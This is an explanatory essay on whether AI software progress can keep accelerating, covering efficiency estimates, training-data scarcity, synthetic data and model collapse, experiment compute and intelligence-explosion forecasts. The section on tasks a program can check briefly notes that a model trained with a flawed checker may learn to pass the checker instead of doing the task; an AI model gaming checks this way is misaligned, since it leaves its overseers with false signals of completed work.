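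Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has far more experience and guessed in 2025 that progress was about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. For example, when a lab buys more chips, the share of their capacity it uses might drop from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then restore the 60%, the lab might record a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency, even though the growth of its compute already includes that improvement. Amodei may also have been including better data, in which case the two estimates are closer than they seem.

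### What needing less has meant so far

Most of this evidence fits a fall of about 2-fold to 3-fold a year in the compute needed for pretraining alone. The 2024 estimate is 2.7, Gundlach and colleagues calculate 2.2, and the small-scale comparisons by Patel and Han and by Byrnes give slightly less than 2. The higher estimates also include some of the gains from RL and from copying stronger models. A total near Ho's 10-fold is therefore plausible for recent years, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

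Developers have used these gains to build more capable models rather than to spend less, and training compute for the leading models kept growing about fivefold a year. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better software would have produced about 0.3 of those units even if compute had not grown. That is slightly more than half of the progress, though the share is uncertain because *k* is uncertain.

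Developers behind the frontier have seen the largest reductions in the compute they need, and some of these reductions depend on compute that other developers had already used. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT with 3% of its training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT learned from. Estimates of software progress usually count only the smaller model's compute, so when developers use distillation or synthetic data, part of the measured reduction is compute that someone else used.

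Models have also become cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that, among open models, better algorithms cut the price of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions by a factor of 3.2 a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8). Cheaper hardware cut it by another factor of about 1.3. Byrnes attributes most of the algorithmic gain to distillation, since each stronger model can be used to train a better small one.

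The need for data has not fallen in the same way. Between 2019 and 2025, public datasets became better and far larger, and labs began paying experts to write material the web did not contain. Developers needed less compute to reach a given capability partly because they put more work into their data. Further reductions of this kind depend on finding or making even better data.

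## Whether AI can do without more human data

The supply of human text grows far more slowly than compute, so developers increasingly have more compute than they can use on new human text. They can train on the same text again, have models write new text, or give models tasks that a program can check. These methods all use extra compute to make up for missing data, and each works up to a point.

### Training on the same text again

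Until a few years ago, most language models read their training text only once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out what happens when they read it more often. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted this formula to their results:

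effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)), with R* ≈ 15

U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of extra passes after the first. Three extra passes make the text worth 3.7 times its size in fresh text, slightly less than the 4 times it would be worth if every pass used fresh text. Fifteen extra passes make it worth 10.5 times its size, and no amount of repetition can make it worth more than 16 times.

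Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that R* is not a constant. It shrinks as models get larger and as they have more text per parameter. Their fit, from models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, is R* = e^10.93 × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41. With 20 tokens per parameter, the two formulas give these values for repeated text, as a multiple of its size:

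| Passes through the text | Muennighoff and colleagues | Qin and colleagues, 600 million parameters | Qin and colleagues, 70 billion parameters (extrapolated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 16 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The usual estimate of the text stock assumes a factor of three to five. A factor of 1.6 would cut it from about 400 trillion tokens to 160 trillion. But the last column extrapolates a long way, and the 8.7-billion-parameter model suggests that it is too pessimistic. By the newer formula, that model's loss should have been about 2% higher than with fresh text, not 0.5%. (The two teams used different text, so this is only a rough check.)

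Repeating training data harms sparse models more than ordinary ones. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that small ordinary models could be trained on the same text about eight times with little harm, while sparse ones began to get worse at four. By 32 passes, the sparse models had lost their usual advantage. A sparse model sends each token to a few specialized parts, and the pattern of which tokens go where is set early in training. Each part is then trained repeatedly on the same small set of tokens and memorizes them. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training helped a great deal, but nothing fully matched fresh text. Sparse models also need more text than ordinary ones, so their popularity makes the shortage worse.

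Memorization is the main obstacle to training many times on the same text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for ways around it using only 200 million tokens. With ordinary methods, the loss fell to 3.75, and then more passes or larger models made it worse. They fixed this by raising weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, to as much as 30 times its usual strength. Larger models then kept improving, toward a projected limit of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the limit to 3.17. Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match that.

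The factor of 5.17 applies to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble the researchers trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. Training it took roughly 10,000 times as much compute as a single pass over 200 million tokens with a model of the size the Chinchilla rule recommends for that much text. A developer who already uses 10²⁶ FLOP for a training run can't use 10,000 times as much.

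The method is more practical for specialized data. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the usual way on the full 73-billion-token dataset.

Developers can also get more text by filtering less, since strict filters keep only a few percent of the web. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. For the smallest models, most of the filtered versions worked better than the raw text, however long the models trained. Models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the raw text once they had trained long enough. Even documents with their words in random order eventually helped,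 perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appear close together.

Filtering still makes sense today. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that training for ten passes over strictly filtered text can give better results than one pass over an unfiltered set ten times as large. Unfiltered text gives better results only when compute is plentiful. For a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that this would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, around 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run. The discarded web text is therefore a reserve of training data, but developers are years away from being able to use it well.

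### Having models write new text

The simplest kind of synthetic data is rewritten text. For example, a model can turn a web page into an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. Rewriting adds few new facts, but a model trained on several wordings of a fact is more likely to learn the fact instead of memorizing one sentence.

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third web text rewritten by a model and two-thirds ordinary web text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewrites alone were no better than web text, and textbooks that a model had written from scratch were clearly worse. Part of the gain may have come from the rewriting cleaning up the text,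 because the web text in the comparison was unfiltered.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured how much human text synthetic text can replace. They trained a small model on 200 million tokens of web text and up to 32 rewrites of every document. The rewrites contained about 18 times as much text as the originals, but they helped the model only as much as 48% more human text would have. Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long document raised that figure to 64%. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting a model's reasoning between them raised it to 80%.

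Llama 3.1 8B, which generated this material, had already been trained on trillions of other tokens, so some of the benefit may come from outside knowledge it added. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains all of the benefit and expect the method to work when a model rewrites its own training data, but they did not test this by training a model from scratch.

The value of rewrites at larger scale is disputed. According to Qin and colleagues' formula, unlimited paraphrases help a model with 600 million parameters as much as 72% more text would, but help one with 7 billion only as much as 3% more. A model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, so a larger model may have had little to learn from them. *Demystifying Synthetic Data* also found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text, but it found no benefit from generating that text with a model larger than about 8 billion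 parameters.

*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports much better results from synthetic text tailored to what the model has yet to learn. Its method yielded up to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the human text did. In models with 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, it also beat training on the same amount of fresh human text. How synthetic text is made therefore matters a great deal, but nobody has published a comparable test at the size of a leading model. Patel and Han say labs use a lot of synthetic data but leave open how far it can extend a corpus.

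Some researchers have tried adding a first stage of training that uses patterns generated by simple programs instead of language. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that this can help when human text is very scarce and the extra compute is not counted toward the training budget. When it was counted, ordinary text did as well or better in every case.

Distillation can also get more out of a fixed amount of text. In 2025, Kim and colleagues used it to compress an ensemble of eight models into one, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Distillation helped even when the student model was as large as its teacher. The best single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, while a new model of the same size, trained on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the first, reached about 3.43. One theory is that such a student acts like an ensemble of its teacher and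 itself.

### When synthetic data makes models worse

Training on model output can also make models much worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a chain of models, each on the previous one's output. Over the generations, the models reflected the original data less and less accurately, an effect called model collapse.

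When each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain village, and a perfect model of those documents writes a million new ones. The chance that none of them mentions the village is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If none does, the next model cannot learn about the village, and neither can any model after it. Common things last longer, but each generation loses a little more variety and adds its own mistakes.

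In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues further trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34. Each later model was trained only on text generated by the previous one. These models did worse, though their perplexity stayed far below 115. When each later model was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance declined only slightly.

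Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained a series of language models on children's stories, with each model generating stories to train the next. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier data. They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. When data accumulate, generation *i* adds an error proportional to 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays below 1.65 times that of the first model, however many generations follow.

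Even when the damage from synthetic data is bounded, training on it may not help. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on a growing amount of synthetic data can still end up worse than one trained only on the real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a stronger theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This happens because synthetic data can contain a consistent error, which doesn't average out when more data is added in the same proportions.

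Kang and colleagues did not find this problem with rewrites at the scales they tested, presumably because each rewrite stays close to a human document. They did find the pattern the theory predicts in mixtures with model-written textbooks. Those experiments cover only one generation, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if models learned from the writing of models that had themselves learned from other models.

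Checking the synthetic data is another defence. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which models trained on only the verified part of a synthetic dataset outperformed models trained on all of it, and in some settings also outperformed models trained on the full human-written dataset. Checking adds information the model lacked about which of its answers are right.

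### Learning from tasks that a program can check

An RL environment consists of a task, some software in which the model can act, and a program that scores the result. The task might be to make a piece of software run faster without changing what it does. The scoring program then runs tests to confirm that the output is the same and measures how long the software takes to run.

Nobody needs to know the best answer in advance. If the model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, 500 attempts will almost certainly include at least one success to learn from. The developer can then ask for an even faster program. The model can thus produce a better solution than any person has written, whereas a model that only imitates human solutions has no example of a better one to learn from.

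Models can also write problems, because some problems are easier to create than to solve. For example, a program can quickly multiply two large prime numbers to create a factoring problem, whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. But people still supply much of the material for realistic tasks. For instance, the start-up Mechanize builds environments out of existing software, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations.

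Generating these attempts takes compute. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites guesses that labs spend about 20% of their compute on producing data.

The method depends on the checker's accuracy, and the checker's flaws matter more as tasks get harder. Suppose a checker approves every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 1,000 attempts give 500 correct answers and 10 wrong ones that pass. If it is right only 1% of the time, they give 10 correct answers and about 20 wrong ones that pass, so two-thirds of the approved data are wrong. The model may then learn to produce answers that pass the checker instead of doing the task. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reaches a related conclusion for simple statistical models, where the effect of filtering depends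 on how biased and selective the checker is and can be helpful or harmful.

For many valuable skills, there is no easy way to check a model's work. It may take a year to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and experts may still disagree. Practice on tasks that are easy to check might improve judgement elsewhere, but Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes such generalization as occasional and hard to track.

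### Davidson's argument about an intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson asked whether shortages of data would prevent a software intelligence explosion in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Davidson concludes that they would slow it down without stopping it from accelerating, and separates three things that a developer might lack:

- **Quantity** means more data of a kind the developer already has, such as more programming tasks of the same difficulty.
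- **Quality** means better demonstrations of the same skills, such as expert solutions in place of average ones.
- **Coverage** means data about skills that are missing altogether, such as how to operate a machine in a factory.

Davidson thinks a lack of data could significantly delay AI taking over AI research. There is plenty of code to learn from but little data that shows good research judgement. If RL continues to generalize poorly, labs may have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the research organisation GovAI, largely agrees about this stage. He told Transformer that data will slow an intelligence explosion because AI needs it to master research in the first place.

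Davidson does not expect the quantity of data to matter once the intelligence explosion has begun. Forecasts assume continued software progress, which he describes as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. So far only the need for compute has clearly fallen, but his conclusion still seems right because a lab with a fixed stock of chips can't process ever more tokens.

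Quality is a more serious problem. So far, developers have improved their data by filtering human text, paying experts and setting tasks as hard as building existing software. These methods all rely on existing human skill. To surpass the best human work, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves. They could think for a long time about a problem and train the next model to reach the same answer quickly, or design environments that require better software than anyone has written. Davidson expects both methods to work but to be harder than learning from people. He notes that data in many areas are already close to the best human level and that progress there may not have slowed, which he takes as evidence that any slowdown may be small.

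New techniques create a further problem, which Davidson calls a paradigm tax. By the time AI systems match human researchers, they will have learned about today's methods from millions of articles, forum answers and programs. If they then invent a replacement for the Transformer, no such material will exist for it. A person could learn the new method from one good paper, but models need far more examples. The AI systems would have to write a large and varied set of explanations and exercises. Until they did, they might be worse at using their own inventions than at using the old methods.

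Labs probably face a small version of this problem already, because they do not publish their newest methods. Their models can still read internal code and notes while working. In AI research, unlike in most fields, a model can also test its understanding of a new technique by running it. The problem therefore looks manageable, although the weak results from rewriting suggest that training on a thousand lessons generated from one paper will not work as well as training on the work of a thousand independent authors.

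Davidson still expects acceleration because both difficulties apply equally to every later step. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 10, 8 and 6.4 months. If missing human data makes each take 50% longer, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months. The process is slower, but each step still takes 80% as long as the one before. Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

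The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the penalty staying the same. If the penalty grew by 25% with each step, each of the three advances would take 15 months and the acceleration would be gone. Much slower growth in the penalty may be enough to cancel the acceleration. In the simple model with returns to research (r) of 1.2, the penalty would only have to grow by 12% with each doubling of software efficiency. In the central case of Davidson's own forecast with Houlden, it would only have to grow by 3% or 4%.

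Losing human data may also lower r itself. Davidson accepts that if software progress ran at half speed without growing training runs, the estimate of r should be halved. Similar reasoning could apply to data. Better data accounted for about two-thirds of the doublings in efficiency that Patel and Han measured. If gains from data came half as fast for the same growth in research effort, total progress would slow by a third, and an r of 1.2 would become 0.8. No experiment yet shows whether losing human data would lower r in this way or add a fixed delay at each step, as Davidson assumes. His conclusion that data would not stop progress is therefore much safer than his conclusion that progress would keep accelerating.

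### Learning ordinary jobs

After an explosion in AI research, AI systems would still know little about most jobs and would need examples of the work to learn them. Davidson expects that by then they will have found a way to learn from as little data as people need, or less. This might come from a new training method, better learning within a session, or practice on synthetic data.

If 1,000 people in one job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would record about 333 years of experience, which Davidson rounds to 300. At 40 hours a week, that is nearly 700,000 hours. If workers take in 2,000 words an hour, the rate Patel assumes for people in general, the recordings would contain about 1.4 billion words, or 1.8 billion tokens. That is about one part in 20,000 of a current training set, but nearly half as much as the mathematical text Kim and colleagues used to greatly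 improve an existing model. Even a model trained with today's methods could therefore learn something from the recordings.

But 333 years of experience recorded in four-month pieces would not show the long-term results of people's decisions. The recordings would cover every stage of a three-year construction project, but not how a decision made in the first month had turned out by the last. Recording more people would not fix this. The recordings would have to run for longer, though old records could partly substitute where firms have kept them.

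A sceptic may also doubt that a learning method developed on computer tasks would work in a hospital or a factory. Davidson answers that people confuse trained networks with learning methods. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method works for both games. The Transformer was designed for text and also works for images, sound and robots. Human learning evolved long before physics or medicine existed, yet people can learn both. AI companies could test whether a method carries over as they go, by developing it on mathematics and code and then trying it on accounting software, online games and a few real jobs.

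These examples show that one method can learn in many fields when it has enough data from each, but they are weaker evidence that it would learn quickly in every field. AlphaZero could play millions of games because the rules of chess and Go are easy to simulate, and a Transformer that handles images still needs many images. Human learning is the best example for Davidson's view, since it is both general and fast.

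In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Reed argues that a system needs a source of problems to get good at solving them, and that the only source is slow, laborious contact with the real world. On this view, AI companies could not produce broadly capable superintelligence inside a data center and would have to deploy their systems first. The argument seems too strong for mathematics and programming, where computers can supply endless problems, but plausible for work such as negotiation or running a business, where nobody can simulate the other people involved well enough.

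Firms may also refuse to share what they know. Their data can set them apart from competitors, and an AI company that trained on it could sell the resulting AI to those competitors. AI companies currently win business customers by promising not to train on their data. Davidson thinks an AI company could offer a firm more than the data is worth to the firm, perhaps paying in the AI company's shares. If the firm still refused, the two could agree that only that firm could use the AI trained on its data.

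That second deal is easier to accept, but it conflicts with the example of 1,000 workers, which depends on pooling data. A firm with ten accountants would collect only about three years of experience in four months. Davidson grants that learning would be slower this way, and that distrust, employees' resistance and legal limits could delay some deals. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because firms that refused these deals would lose to competitors that accepted them. Government offices and monopolies don't face that competition, so they could withhold their data for much longer.

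## Whether research can speed up without more compute

Better software lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. They can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a training method will help, so they usually have to train one model with the change and another without it, then compare them.

Small tests use little compute, but they can make a method look better or worse than it would be at a larger scale. When Mohri and colleagues filtered web text, most filters improved the smallest models but worsened the performance of larger ones that trained for long enough. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the opposite error with mixture of experts, a common design for sparse models. In his made-up numbers, it cuts the compute needed by a factor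 of only 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher with only enough compute for the small run might well discard the idea.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and has a third as much compute for experiments. That is too little for even one full-size test, but enough for about 330 tests at a thousandth of full size. If the lab split this compute among a million AI researchers, each would get about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than the small run in Davidson's example.

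### How far thinking can replace experiments

More researchers can partly make up for scarce compute by discarding bad ideas before testing them, checking code for mistakes, and designing small experiments that answer more questions. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another using the elasticity of substitution, σ. Here, σ is the percentage by which a lab raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price of compute halves, a lab with σ = 2 uses four times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 0.5 it uses only 41% more, and with σ = 0 it doesn't change the ratio, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute.

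Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula to calculate what this means for research:

research effort = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight of compute. Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, and count today's amount of each as 1. If labour grows while compute stays fixed, research effort grows by these factors:

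| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles research effort, but when it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute.

An intelligence explosion on fixed chips is therefore plausible if σ and the returns to research (r) are both above 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and progress could keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. But in that case a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, fixed experiment compute could cut r to a third of its value, as Ho and Whitfill found.

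### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute for 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

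They then measured the input differently, on the idea that researchers may need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the leading models, rather than compute as such. Those experiments get more expensive as training runs grow. The estimate of σ then fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

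The two answers differ because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both versions, compute took a growing share of research spending. If the input is a unit of compute, that share grew as the input got cheaper, which is what happens when buyers can use it in place of other inputs. If the input is a large experiment, the share grew as experiments became more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

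Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. As a result, each company in their data has enough research compute for exactly a third of a full-size experiment a year. The low estimate is therefore not based on how many large experiments companies really ran, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong.

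The high estimate has problems too. Calculating compute prices differently lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1. Taking the size of training runs into account also changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

If the number of chips were fixed, training runs would stop growing, but a lab still could not run more full-size tests. A method that doubles training efficiency makes each test twice as informative, but it also improves the final model by the same factor, so the tests remain just as small relative to that model.

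A lab can speed up research without more compute by learning more from small tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, the lab could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems will be no better than people at predicting the results of large runs from small ones. If AI systems are much better at this, research could speed up even with a low σ. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

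Some forecasts leave out compute limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a software intelligence explosion in 49% of its simulations, but notes that its model does not cover limits on experiment compute or training compute. Including them could only lower the figure.

### Whether growing training runs inflated past gains

A second objection is to the estimates of r. They rely on the measured growth in software efficiency, and part of that growth may come from larger training runs, as in Byrnes's example of a field that changed only the size of its models. During a software intelligence explosion there would be few extra chips, so r would be lower than the historical estimate.

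Davidson accepts that scale-dependent improvements make an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small if companies measure progress as he guesses they do. Suppose a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. It uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to calculate that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The measured gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

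To remove the effect of growing compute, the company would use its 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. That model would be somewhat worse than one trained with more compute. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain at fixed compute would be a factor of 2.5.

The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. Frequent comparisons also keep the same improvement from being counted more than once. Once the company's 2025 methods include mixture of experts, it is part of the baseline, and any further benefit from larger runs no longer looks like new progress.

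Even so, a modest correction can matter when r is close to 1. Lowering the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces the number of doublings from 1.74 to 1.32, or by 24%. The same percentage reduction would lower an r of 2 to about 1.5, and an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a reduction because hardware would stop bringing new easy discoveries, so applying the full correction might partly double-count that effect.

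The real correction could be larger than in the example. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as compute to the power of 0.39, and training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If every improvement in a year behaved like the Transformer, larger runs would account for a factor of about 1.9 in a 3.3-fold gain, and r would fall by about half. That is close to a worst case, because the later refinements they tested helped about equally at every size, though those refinements did not include mixture of experts.

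Davidson's proposed measurement could also be slightly too low. A company chooses its 2026 methods because they work well in 2026-sized runs. If its number of chips had stayed fixed, its researchers would have looked for methods that suited smaller runs. But larger runs may reveal problems and ideas that nobody would have noticed in smaller ones, and retraining at the old scale can't show whether discoveries would continue without the larger runs.

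AI companies could run this calculation now, and Davidson asks them to publish the results. Outsiders would also need to know how research staff, AI labour and experiment compute grew over the same period, and how large the experiments were. Those figures would replace the assumption that weakens Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

Records alone may not separate the effects of labour and compute, because companies usually increased both at once. Ho and Whitfill therefore argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that experiments are the best way to get better evidence. A company could give similar teams different amounts of compute and measure how much less the teams with less compute achieved. Whitfill and Wu also hope to estimate σ from randomized trials.

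### How long each round takes

Even with enough experiment compute, a lab has to build an improved model before the model can help with research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one round of this feedback loop the generation time. Many forecasts treat progress as continuous, as if each small discovery immediately improved the AIs doing the research. Under that assumption, growth can reach infinity on a particular date. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any date, so growth cannot reach infinity by then.

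A singularity, in this mathematical sense, requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum stays finite. If successive generations took 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, infinitely many would fit into 4 years. If the times shrank more slowly, with the second generation taking half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total would grow without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it highly unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily short, because the time to train a new model would eventually stop falling.

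But research can accelerate without a singularity. In the simple model of an intelligence explosion with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 30 days, software became a thousand times as efficient in 188 days. If the AI researchers instead improve only when a new model is ready, once every 90 days, efficiency rises by factors of about 4.3, 5.3, 6.8 and 9.3 in successive rounds. It passes a thousandfold after 360 days, which is roughly twice as long, but each round still brings a larger gain than the last. With a new model every 30 days, reaching a thousandfold takes 240 days.

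Labs can also use efficiency gains to shorten training, but the more they shorten it, the less the model improves. After a tenfold efficiency gain, a lab could train a model as good as its last one in 10 days instead of 100, or train for 100 days and get a better model. Some improvements avoid this tradeoff because they don't require training from scratch. AI systems can further train an existing model, or rewrite the software through which it uses tools and manages its work. Each round of such improvements could be much shorter, though it may bring less improvement.

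### How many researchers can work at once

Adding researchers also helps only if they can do useful work at the same time. Two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), by Epoch AI's head of economics, gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. With today's tools, no number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to try changes, see what happens and build on the results.

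Standard models have no such ceiling. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, a million times as much labour makes progress 63 times as fast, and a trillion times as much makes it about 4,000 times as fast.

Trammell proposes that at any given time there is a limit to how much research effort a field can use productively. Better tools raise the limit. They include simulators that let engineers test several changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. What happens then depends on how quickly these tools improve:

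- If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the usual forecast still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than the technology they are improving, an explosion still occurs, but takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

Two features of AI research limit how much it can speed up. Some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to spend time dividing up the work, learning from each other's results and combining their findings.

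The second problem may be easier for AI systems than for people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

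In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. Trammell is less sceptical. He still thinks that automated research will probably produce an explosion, but that the case for one is incomplete until someone measures the limit. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on a problem before extra ones mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that number.

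### Lambert's case for friction

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects repetition and other losses to prevent a runaway feedback loop. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) predicts that AI models will become central to building their successors, but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. But he also wrote in March 2026 that a year or more of rapid progress lay ahead.

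One of his reasons is that AI agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's loss, but building a good model requires balancing many goals. A model with a lower loss is not always more useful. He thinks over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after pretraining, lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at other things. The best human researchers make many separate ideas work together, and he thinks this will be much harder for agents than improving each part.

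This objection applies least to research on training efficiency, because agents can measure progress with a single number, the compute needed to reach a given loss. But faster efficiency gains would not be enough by themselves to cause an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that an explosion requires rapid improvement in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it does per unit of compute. Lambert's argument implies that the share of tasks will be the limiting factor. The paper estimates from recent progress that this share is probably growing fast enough, while research per unit of compute is improving at close to the required rate.

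Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, is more optimistic that AI can learn the whole job. He had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but AI's progress in fields with checkable answers changed his mind during 2026. He now thinks AI systems as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away. His argument answers Lambert only if skill at checkable tasks carries over to choosing and combining research ideas.

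Lambert also appeals to Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. Allen's evidence was that the number of patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But models of an intelligence explosion already include the growing difficulty of discoveries, and a fall in patents per person does not show what would happen if the number of researchers doubled every few months. The complexity brake would support Lambert's forecast only if discoveries became harder faster than the supply of AI researchers grew.

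### Naam's case for a weak loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a self-sustaining loop is one in which each gain leads to another of equal size, the loop now returns only 10% to 20% of each gain. Adding up all the later rounds gives a total of 1.11 to 1.25 times the original improvement (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … at the upper end), which is useful but not explosive.

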